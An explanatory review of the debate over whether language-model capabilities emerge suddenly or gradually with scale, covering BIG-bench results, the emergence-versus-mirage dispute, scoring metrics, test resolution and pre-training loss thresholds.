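# Do AI capabilities emerge suddenly or gradually? Reading the evidence from benchmark batteries

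## The question, the data, and what counts as sudden

When developers train larger language models, most test scores rise at a fairly steady rate. But some stay near zero, or at the level of random guessing, through several model sizes and then rise sharply between one model and the next. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether a new ability appears at a particular scale in these cases, or whether the ability was growing all along and the test didn't detect it until later.

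Whether capabilities emerge suddenly or gradually affects how well we can forecast them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, points out that if a small increase in scale or training time can produce a new capability, then testing a half-trained model gives limited assurance about the finished one, and trends fitted to small models are of limited use for predicting large ones. If capabilities grow gradually, the same tests can give early warning.

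### Benchmarks, batteries and latent variables

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, which comes up often in this literature, consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. A model that guesses gets about 25%, so a flat stretch at 25% on MMLU means the same as a flat stretch at 0% on a test with open answers.

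A battery is a group of benchmarks that researchers run on the same models and analyse together. The results form a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) summarises work by Sun and Wang (2025) that used two large score matrices. The first covers 1,186 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, and the second covers 4,569 models and six harder benchmarks.

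Researchers also need a measure of the models themselves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Pre-training loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better. Many papers report it as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

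A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from correlations among things they can observe. The standard example comes from psychology. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, argued that one general factor lay behind people's results on different mental tests, because those results were correlated. He had difficulty defining what the factor measured, as Science News' *Essence of g* recounts. Researchers can apply the same reasoning to models' scores on a battery of benchmarks, but they face the same difficulty. Latent variables matter for the question of suddenness because a jump on one benchmark may be specific to that benchmark, or it may come from a jump in something that all the benchmarks share.

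### Where the dispute began

The first large body of evidence came from BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, which Srivastava and colleagues published in 2022. It involved 450 researchers and 204 tasks, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Scores rose smoothly with model size on most tasks, but on others they stayed near zero for a while and then jumped, which the BIG-bench team called breakthrough behaviour.

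In the same year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected such cases from several model families in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and established the terminology. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend of the smaller models. On a graph, performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then rises well above random. They contrasted this with loss, which falls along a regular curve over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale.

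One of their plotted examples is an arithmetic task from BIG-bench that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3's score then rises sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters), and LaMDA's at 10²³ FLOP (68 billion). On another example, a test of word meaning called Word in Context, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes, around 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The GPT-3 team suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the problem and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that redesign, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 540 billion parameters. Anyone extending the GPT-3 curve would have concluded that scale did not help on this task.

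Wei and colleagues allow that an ability can emerge at different scales in different models. They list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beats chance while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion do not, and they suggest better training data and architecture as possible reasons. The scale also depends on how often a model must succeed before we say it has the ability. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, repeat much-cited figures for three-digit addition: 1% correct at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues put the emergence of three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion. Someone who required reliable addition would have put it at 175 billion or more.

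All these models are several generations old, and nobody now doubts that a language model can add three-digit numbers. The curves still matter because later studies re-examined them and disputed the same points.

### Sudden along which axis?

Whether a change is sudden depends on what the graph's horizontal axis measures. Studies of emergence use model scale, progress through a single training run, or release date.

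Each point on a graph of scale is a finished model, and the scale axis shows either parameters or training compute. These usually rise together within a model family, but they don't always do so across families. Chinchilla, for example, has a quarter of the parameters of the earlier Gopher model but used similar compute. The points are sparse because each requires a full training run.

On a graph of one training run, each point is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through, and the horizontal axis shows the number of training steps or tokens. Researchers can save as many checkpoints as they want. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of abrupt change during training: "abrupt learning", a sudden drop in the training loss, and "grokking", a sudden gain on unseen examples after the training loss has settled.

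An ability can appear late in training without appearing suddenly. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked accuracy on a logical deduction task during the training of Pythia 2.8B, an open model with many saved checkpoints. Accuracy was 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. It rose 24 points in 40,000 steps, then 26 points in the next 93,000. On those three readings, the ability appeared late and then improved more slowly, though a short burst between two readings would not show.

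The same ability can appear suddenly as models get larger but gradually over training. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested checkpoints from six sizes of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. They picked out six tasks on which the finished models showed a breakthrough, meaning that scores stayed low up to a critical size and then jumped. Over training, accuracy on those six tasks grew gradually. However, the curves for single tasks were so noisy that they could hide a modest step. Average accuracy on the six tasks also climbed steeply once perplexity fell below 8, so gradual growth over training does not rule out a faster stretch.

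The same study shows how much the choice of axis matters. At equal training compute, the smaller OPT models outscored the larger ones, except for the smallest. At equal numbers of training tokens, the larger models scored higher. At equal perplexity, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped.

The reverse can also happen, with an ability changing abruptly during training but showing no jump across model sizes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Olsson and colleagues on the ability of 34 models to learn from examples in the prompt. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A graph of the fully trained models by size would show no threshold among those with two or more layers, because all of them had already gone through the change.

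Calendar time is the axis that matters most to the public and to governments, but it is the hardest to interpret because laboratories release models at uneven intervals and in uneven sizes. Suppose five models score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The scores form a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. If the first three models come out a year apart and the other two follow within two months, scores climb 10 points a year for two years and then 20 points in two months, even though the relation between compute and ability hasn't changed.

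The Word in Context benchmark gives a similar example with real models. GPT-3 scored at chance in 2020, and Chinchilla still did in 2022, but PaLM scored above chance that same year. The change looks sudden by date because it falls within a single year, but it could have occurred anywhere in a fivefold range of compute that contains no models. Successive releases also differ in data, architecture and later fine-tuning, so a jump between release dates is not by itself evidence that scale caused it.

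### Three ways to define a sudden change

Even with the axis settled, "sudden" can mean at least three things that researchers can check.

Wei and colleagues define suddenness as a **failure of extrapolation**, meaning that a larger model scores far above the trend fitted to smaller models. If five models, from smallest to largest, score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, a straight line through the first four scores correctly predicts the fifth. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40, the line predicts 4, which is 36 points too low.

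Whether a score could have been predicted depends on the curve the forecaster fits as well as on the models. A straight line through the first two addition scores (1% and 8%), drawn against the logarithm of the parameter count, predicts about 32% at 175 billion parameters, so the real score of 80% looks like a leap. But a percentage can't keep rising in a straight line, and a forecaster might reasonably fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at 0 and 100. Through the same two points, that curve predicts about 99%, and the real score falls short. Two scores this low don't determine either curve well, and a few more right answers from the smallest model would change the logistic forecast considerably.

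Whether an ability counts as emergent also depends on which models are available. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes an extreme case in which developers had only ever built models large enough to have an ability. No one would have seen smaller models fail, so the ability would not count as emergent. The same work quotes Joshua Kimrey, who asked in the online discussion of the Wei paper how to tell an emergent ability from a merely surprising behaviour. The definition provides no good way to do this because it doesn't specify how large a miss has to be.

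**A jump concentrated in one step.** BIG-bench has a numerical version of this idea, a pair of measures called linearity and breakthroughness. Write *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the scores of the models in order of increasing scale. In the form in which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate them, the two measures are

$$L=\frac{I(y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}\qquad\qquad B=\frac{I(y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

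where *I*(*y*) is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest does. Both measures thus divide the overall gain by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. They differ in what counts as typical. The mean of the squares is sensitive to one very large step, which makes the denominator of *L* large and *L* small. The median ignores one very large step, so *B* becomes large when most steps are tiny and one is not.

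| Scores of five models | Steps | Overall gain | Linearity *L* | Breakthroughness *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 40 / 10 = 4 | 40 / 10 = 4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 40 | 1, 1, 1, 37 | 40 | 40 / 18.5 ≈ 2.2 | 40 / 1 = 40 |

For the uneven series, the squared steps are 1, 1, 1 and 1,369. Their median is 1 and their mean is 343, which has a square root of about 18.5. Breakthroughness differs between the two series by a factor of ten, and linearity by a factor of less than two. Linearity varies less because, for five models whose scores never fall, it must lie between 2, when one step holds the whole gain, and 4, when all the steps are equal.

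Breakthroughness has the opposite defect, because its value depends heavily on the small steps, the part of the curve that matters least. The series 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 40 looks almost the same as 0, 1, 2, 3, 40 on a graph, yet its *B* is 400 instead of 40. If the first four scores are all exactly 0, the median step is 0 and *B* is undefined. Random variation can instead make *B* too small. On a 100-question multiple-choice test, models that are guessing can easily differ by four points, and a true leap of 40 points would then give a *B* of only about 10.

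This matters when someone sets a cut-off. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer and co-authors, in their critique of emergence, counted a case as emergent only if a score of this kind exceeded 100. Berti and colleagues consider that too strict and suggest that values between 20 and 100 might also qualify. But they calculate a score of 8.5 for the series 5, 10, 20, 90, which they offer as an obvious jump, and that is below even their own lower figure of 20. The series 0, 1, 2, 3, 40 would pass at 20 and fail at 100. No value of *B* marks the boundary between sudden and gradual, and the measure is better suited to ranking tasks within one set of models than to classifying them as sudden or gradual.

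Another problem is that the formulas use the scale of the models only to put them in order, and ignore how far apart they are. The addition score rose by 7 points between the 6-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, and by 72 points, about ten times as much, between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. But the second gap in scale is much wider. Per tenfold increase in parameters, the score rose by about 21 points across the first gap and 64 across the second, or about three times as much. Some of the apparent jump comes from having no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

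Xia and colleagues used the same two measures to choose their tasks, but found them insufficient and checked each curve by eye. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on a counting task many times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. As the models grew, scores rose almost linearly with one seed but jumped with another. A high *B* from one training run per size may therefore reflect those particular runs more than the task.

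A third definition calls a change sudden if there is a **statistical break in a trend**, meaning that the trend's level or slope shifts by more than noise explains. This is the most demanding of the three definitions because it requires an estimate of the noise and enough models on both sides of the supposed break. The series 0, 1, 2, 3, 40 cannot meet it because, with only one score after the jump, no test can distinguish between a new level, a steeper slope, and a single odd result.

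The large leaderboard tables come closer to the data the definition requires. Sun and Wang tested their twelve benchmarks for the effect of model size, and Berti and colleagues report that none showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues describe. The curves were continuous and often wavy, and on some of the harder benchmarks they fell at the largest sizes. This is evidence against sharp transitions being common across the whole population of models, but it is weaker evidence against them in any one family. The method fits smooth curves, so it would tend to smooth out a sudden jump. A leaderboard also mixes models with very different training, and if each family crosses a threshold at its own size, the average will rise gradually.

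The same data can count as sudden under one definition and gradual under another. If a score doubles with every model, the last jump is the largest, but the scores still follow a curve that a forecaster could extend. A trend whose slope doubles in a given year has a clear break, even if no single release stands out.

### Three views of the jumps

The oldest position is that the thresholds are real, and that a model can learn certain concepts or procedures only above a certain scale because smaller models lack the capacity. Wei and colleagues give an intuition for why this might happen. A problem that takes a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least that many layers, and a test of factual knowledge may need enough parameters to store the facts. They acknowledged that they had few compelling explanations, and this intuition does not explain why scores should jump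 once the capacity is there. A real threshold also does not require a sudden change inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes cases in which the mechanism behind an ability develops gradually but the ability appears all at once.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford argue instead that many of the jumps are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring, which makes steady improvement look sudden. They do not dispute that larger models can do more. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that the bolder reports of emergence owe at least as much to the choice of measure as to the models' behaviour. In the same article, Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, replies that for a task such as arithmetic only the right answer matters. Both can be right, because a user who needs correct sums can see an abrupt change even while the number of correct digits rises gradually. The open empirical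 questions are how many jumps remain when the score gives partial credit, and what causes them.

The third view is that "sudden or gradual?" has no answer until someone justifies the scale on which they measure ability. The percentage of right answers ranks models, but it doesn't establish that going from 1% to 8% is a smaller gain in ability than going from 8% to 80%. In the addition figures, progress measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters speeds up threefold, from 21 to 64. A statistician might prefer log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the gain per tenfold increase drops from about 6.4 to about 3.4, so progress slows to about half its earlier rate. Both calculations use the same three scores and both scales are legitimate, so a claim of acceleration needs a reason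 to prefer one over the other.

Krakauer and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the way physics and biology use the word "emergence". They argue that in those fields it means a system has reorganised so that a simpler, higher-level description is enough to predict what it does, as fluid dynamics predicts how a liquid flows without tracking its molecules. Such a change can be gradual, and benchmark scores alone cannot establish it, because the evidence has to come from inside the network. Their objection is mainly to the use of the word, and it leaves open whether scores jump. But even a jump that survived every check on the measurement would not establish what had changed in the model.

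## Choosing the score: how a metric can create or hide a jump

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, but many benchmarks give a point only if the whole answer is right. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) bases its critique of emergence largely on this mismatch.

### From single tokens to whole answers

Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the correct answer is *L* tokens long. If mistakes at different positions are independent of one another, the chance of a fully correct answer is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times:

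$$\text{score}=p^{L}$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right (*p*) | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five expected mistakes but adds only 11 percentage points to the score, while going from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer than two and adds 80 points.

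The graphs in the emergence literature have model size on the horizontal axis, so the argument also needs a link between size and *p*. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo take it from the regular fall in loss with model size, known as a scaling law. If *N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and *α* are constants for a model family (with *α* negative), then

$$p=\exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{score}=\exp\!\left(-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

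In a hypothetical family of six models, each has ten times the parameters of the one before and half the loss per token, starting from a loss of 2. The chance of getting a single token right climbs steadily: 14%, 37%, 61%, 78%, 88%, 94%. On ten-token answers that must be entirely correct, the first three models all score below 1%, and the next three score 8%, 29% and 54%. A graph of those scores looks like the published examples of emergence, even though the loss halves between the third and fourth models just as it does at every other step.

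In this model, a longer answer delays the rise without making it steeper. Multiplying *L* by ten shifts the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without changing its shape. One-token answers follow the same curve, but their flat stretch lies at sizes so small that no one has tested them.

The independence assumption is false, as the three authors say. A model that forgets to carry a digit may well get the next digit wrong too. When mistakes cluster like this, whole answers are right more often than *p*ᴸ predicts. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, the score equals *p* and exact matching causes no distortion. So the formula shows how large the distortion could be, but its actual size on a given task has to be measured from data.

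Multiple-choice scoring also distorts progress. A question counts as right if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. With two options, raising that probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1, but raising it from 51% to 99% doesn't change the score. The average over many questions of varied difficulty should still rise gradually with model size. It jumps visibly only if many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same size.

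### The three tests

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested the argument on GPT-3's arithmetic. They had the four sizes of GPT-3 then available to outside users, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. Because the outputs were identical, the difference must have come from the scoring.

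The formula also predicts how scores change with answer length, and the results roughly agreed. Accuracy fell geometrically as answers got longer, while edit distance grew almost in proportion to length. The smooth curves are weaker evidence for the mechanism because they rest on only four models spread over a 500-fold range of sizes, which couldn't reveal a step anywhere between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

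They next surveyed BIG-bench. They could not query most of the other model families, so they used published scores to see which metrics the jumps appeared under. If the jumps came from the models, they reasoned, a task that showed one should show it under any reasonable metric. Using the breakthroughness measure described earlier, they found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. They also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, and over 92% of the cases appeared under just two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. That figure would mean less if BIG-bench applied those two metrics to most of its tasks, so changing the metric on a fixed task gives stronger evidence. Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public, showed a jump in multiple-choice grade on some tasks. The jump disappeared when the researchers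 switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest.

The survey also pointed out that some sudden rises could be due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, though those figures multiply to roughly 90,000. With either total, someone who searches that many curves for sudden rises will find some that are only noise.

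For the last test, they tried to produce jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on a standard set of photographs. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new score, the share of images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off. For some cut-offs, this score stayed near zero and then shot up. They got a similar effect with transformers (the type of network behind language models) that classified handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but the rate of getting several in a row correct rose sharply. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump in a system that is improving smoothly, but not how often that happened in the language-model results.

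### What a small test can detect

A test with too few questions can produce a false jump even when the metric is reasonable. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo describe this as a problem of resolution. A test's resolution is the smallest difference it can register, which is one divided by the number of questions.

Suppose a model's true success rate on a task is 0.1%, and the test has 100 questions. The chance that the model scores zero is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The rest of the time, its score will almost always be 1%, which is ten times too high. A smaller model with a success rate of 0.001% would also score zero on nearly every attempt, so the test would hide a hundredfold improvement between the two. When a still larger model reaches 10%, the graph shows a flat line at zero and then a jump.

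A model that scores zero out of 100 could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%. If a model succeeds 0.1% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Measuring that rate to within about a fifth of its value takes about 25 successes, or about 25,000 questions. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated extra arithmetic problems for four GPT-3 models, all four scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the sums.

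Extra arithmetic problems cost almost nothing to write. For most benchmarks, new questions are expensive, and Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proposed asking the same questions many more times instead. Their method, PassUntil, relies on the fact that a language model can give a different answer each time it samples one. The tester keeps sampling answers to a question until a fixed number *r* of them have passed, and records the total number of attempts, *K*. The estimated success rate is

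$$\frac{r}{K}$$

Two passes in 4,000 attempts give an estimate of 0.05%. Hu and colleagues set *r* to 1 or 2 to save computing time and capped attempts at 100,000, so they could detect success rates of around one in 100,000.

These estimates are rough for a single question. With *r* = 1, a lucky early pass greatly inflates the average. At a true rate of 0.1%, the estimates would average about 0.7%. This bias grows relative to the true rate as the true rate shrinks, so it can make small models look closer to large ones than they are. With *r* = 2, the estimates average about twice the true rate, but a roughly constant doubling barely distorts the shape of a curve. The standard correction, (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1), removes the bias but needs at least two passes.

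Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and found that small models that would score zero on an ordinary test sometimes succeeded, and that their success rate rose with size. One of the tasks, guessing a film's title from a string of emoji, was a standard example of emergence. They then forecast the 2.4-billion-parameter model's success rate from the results of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They extrapolated each question separately, because success rates on easy questions reach their maximum while those on hard questions are still near zero.

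| Task (model series) | Forecast | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, writing short programs (1) | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval (2) | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error quoted in the abstract is the best of the four and is surely partly due to luck. The forecasts for Date Understanding and Emoji Movie are still notable, because the success rates are below 0.4% and would usually show up as zero on a 100-question test. However, the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one down, so the forecasts extrapolated only a short distance.

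PassUntil also provides a way to check whether the *p*ᴸ argument is enough. Taking logarithms of the earlier formula twice gives

$$\log(-\log \text{score})=\log L+\alpha\log(N/c)$$

On a graph of log(−log score) against log *N*, this is a straight line, and a longer answer only moves the line up. If a task's results bend away from the line, answer length alone can't explain the results. Hu and colleagues looked for such bends on eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of the eight, the curves were smooth, but success grew faster with model size than it would on a straight line, which the team calls accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts on every question, which left too few points to judge. Each task had only 20 questions, so the result needs repeating on larger tests.

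PassUntil works only on tasks where guessing never succeeds. On a four-option test, guessing alone gives a model a score of 25%, which hides the small improvements PassUntil is meant to detect.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Finer measurement is not enough on multiple-choice tests, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why by tracing how the score is computed. The evaluation software starts with the probability that the model gives to the text of the correct option, out of everything it could have written at that point. The negative logarithm of this probability is the model's loss on that answer, which improves predictably with training compute. The software then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to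 1. Finally, it marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

The last two steps depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose that two models both give the correct option a share of 0.4:

| Shares of the four options (correct one first) | Brier score (lower is better) | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.48 | Right |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.615 | Wrong |

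A model can even go from right to wrong on a multiple-choice question as it improves. Suppose it first gives the correct option a probability of 0.001 and the most likely wrong option 0.0005. After more training, these probabilities rise to 0.01 and 0.02. The model is now ten times as likely to write the correct answer, and the loss on that answer has fallen, but its answer counts as wrong because the wrong option has the higher probability. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, presumably because a better model gives more probability to all plausible answers. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

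They measured this effect in five families of open models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score tracked training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. After the rescaling step, only about 40% did. Accuracy tracked compute even less closely. The other benchmarks followed the same pattern.

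Averaging over many questions doesn't fully solve the problem. Random measurement errors cancel out because some are too high and others too low. But a shift of probability between two wrong options affects accuracy only if either of them was competing with the right one, so there is no reason for the effects to cancel.

This result complicates the original critique, which had offered the Brier score as a smooth alternative to accuracy. The Brier score tracked compute better than accuracy did, but it is calculated after the rescaling step and cannot recover the information lost there, so a continuous score can still be hard to forecast. A continuous score also does not always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found a turning point on MMLU that persisted under the Brier score.

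### Which score matters?

Even when partial credit smooths out a jump, it may not be what anyone wanted to measure. Jason Wei argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. He adds that for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but any rule for how much credit it deserves would be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues similarly object that a smooth substitute does not explain the sudden rise in the score that people care about.

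The objection is stronger for long tasks. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain over a short stretch. Many real tasks, especially reasoning, are like a row of hurdles, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. A program that is 95% correct may not run. For someone assessing risk, a model that can complete nine of the ten steps of a cyberattack is very different from one that can complete all ten, even if their per-step success rates are 90% and 99%. If the steps are independent, the first model succeeds in 35% of attempts and the second in 90%.

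Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo don't deny any of this. They accept that the best metric depends on what people want from a model, and they advise anyone who prefers an all-or-nothing score to collect enough data to measure it properly. They and Wei agree that whole-task success can rise steeply, but disagree about whether the rise was predictable. Wei writes that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it let people forecast the score they care about, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of one that did. The PassUntil forecasts provide some evidence of predictability for small models and a handful of tasks, though mainly by measuring whole-task success more finely, with loss as an aid on the hardest questions, rather than by replacing it with partial credit.

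A more serious weakness in the critique is that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after they had seen the jumps, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2024) points out in an explainer on emergent abilities. An addition problem is easy to score digit by digit, but it is much harder to decide in advance how to give partial credit for a biological weapons plan. The explainer describes a RAND study in which teams with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours devising such plans. There is no obvious continuous measure that would forecast the scale at which a model starts to help with that task. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised a related objection in Quanta Magazine: the critique leaves unexplained which metrics will show abrupt improvement, and when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

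Public accounts of the critique have often gone further than the paper. A Stanford HAI news article, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, quotes Schaeffer as saying that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". According to the Georgetown explainer, the US House science committee described the 2022 work on emergence as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Yet the paper's limitations section cautions against reading it as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities; it claims only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Wei and colleagues had themselves written in 2022 that all-or-nothing metrics might make gradual gains look like emergence.

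On GPT-3's arithmetic, and on the LaMDA tasks that the three authors rescored, the jump depended on the metric. A jump in exact match or multiple-choice accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside a model unless someone has ruled out the scoring and the size of the test as causes. The critique does not show that these causes explain every reported jump, or that every task has a smooth measure.

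### What to report

Much of this dispute could have been avoided if the original graphs had shown a score that matters to users alongside one that measures progress before users would notice it.

| Kind of test | Score that matters to the user | Score to put beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers with one correct form, such as sums | Exact match | Edit distance or log-probability of the correct answer, with the length of the answer |
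| Code and other tasks with many acceptable answers | Share of attempts that pass | The same pass rate on a logarithmic axis, from repeated sampling |
| Multiple choice | Accuracy, with the level of guessing marked | Log-probability of the correct option before rescaling, and the probability of each wrong option |

Code needs separate treatment because many programs can pass the same test. The log-probability of one reference solution is a poor indicator of how likely the model is to find any solution, so Hu and colleagues counted passes directly.

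Both scores need error bars. For a score *s* on *n* independent questions, the usual standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). A score of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. With 1,000 questions, the interval narrows to about 47% to 53%. The difference between two models' scores is more uncertain. If they took separate 100-question tests and both scored near 50%, a gap of up to 14 points could easily be chance. Giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question usually reduces this uncertainty.

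The formula fails when the score is zero, because it gives an error of zero. It is better to report the upper limit, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. If a flat line at zero has error bars reaching 3%, readers can see that the small models may have been improving all along.

Repeated sampling can make results look more certain than they are. A hundred answers to each of 20 questions give 2,000 answers but still cover only 20 questions, and a different 20 might have been easier. Hu and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate this uncertainty. They drew 20 questions at random from their 20, allowing repeats, recalculated the score, and did this 100 times to see how much it varied. This kind of error bar covers only the choice of questions, not the variation between training runs that Zhao and colleagues found when they changed only the random seed. Measuring that variation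 requires training the same model several times.

Developers can also publish each model's answers and option probabilities for every question, so that others can try a different score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could rescore GPT-3 because they could query it, and LaMDA because its outputs were public. They had neither kind of access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so they could not check whether the jumps reported for those models would still appear under a different metric.

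## Explaining jumps that survive a smooth metric

Some curves still bend when the score gives partial credit. Zhao and colleagues put these at 8% of the high-breakthroughness tasks in BIG-bench. That figure appears to be the remainder after Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found 92% of cases under two metrics. But a case found under another metric has not necessarily survived a change of metric, so the 8% is not a count of real jumps. Better evidence comes from the few benchmarks that researchers have scored in several ways, above all MMLU, and from small models they trained for the purpose. There are five main explanations for jumps that survive a smooth metric, and they partly overlap.

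### A threshold in pre-training loss

A model's size is a poor guide to what it has learned. Meta's LLaMA-13B can outscore the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, because it saw more tokens and better-filtered text. Du and colleagues therefore plotted scores against pre-training loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained their own models on one mixture of English and Chinese text, with one architecture and one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so that losses would be comparable across models. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each.

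On eight of their twelve datasets, including reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, all three models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school maths problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. A loss of 2.2 is a perplexity of about 9. Xia and colleagues saw accuracy climb in OPT models at a similar point, once perplexity fell below 8. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models used different text and tokenizers.

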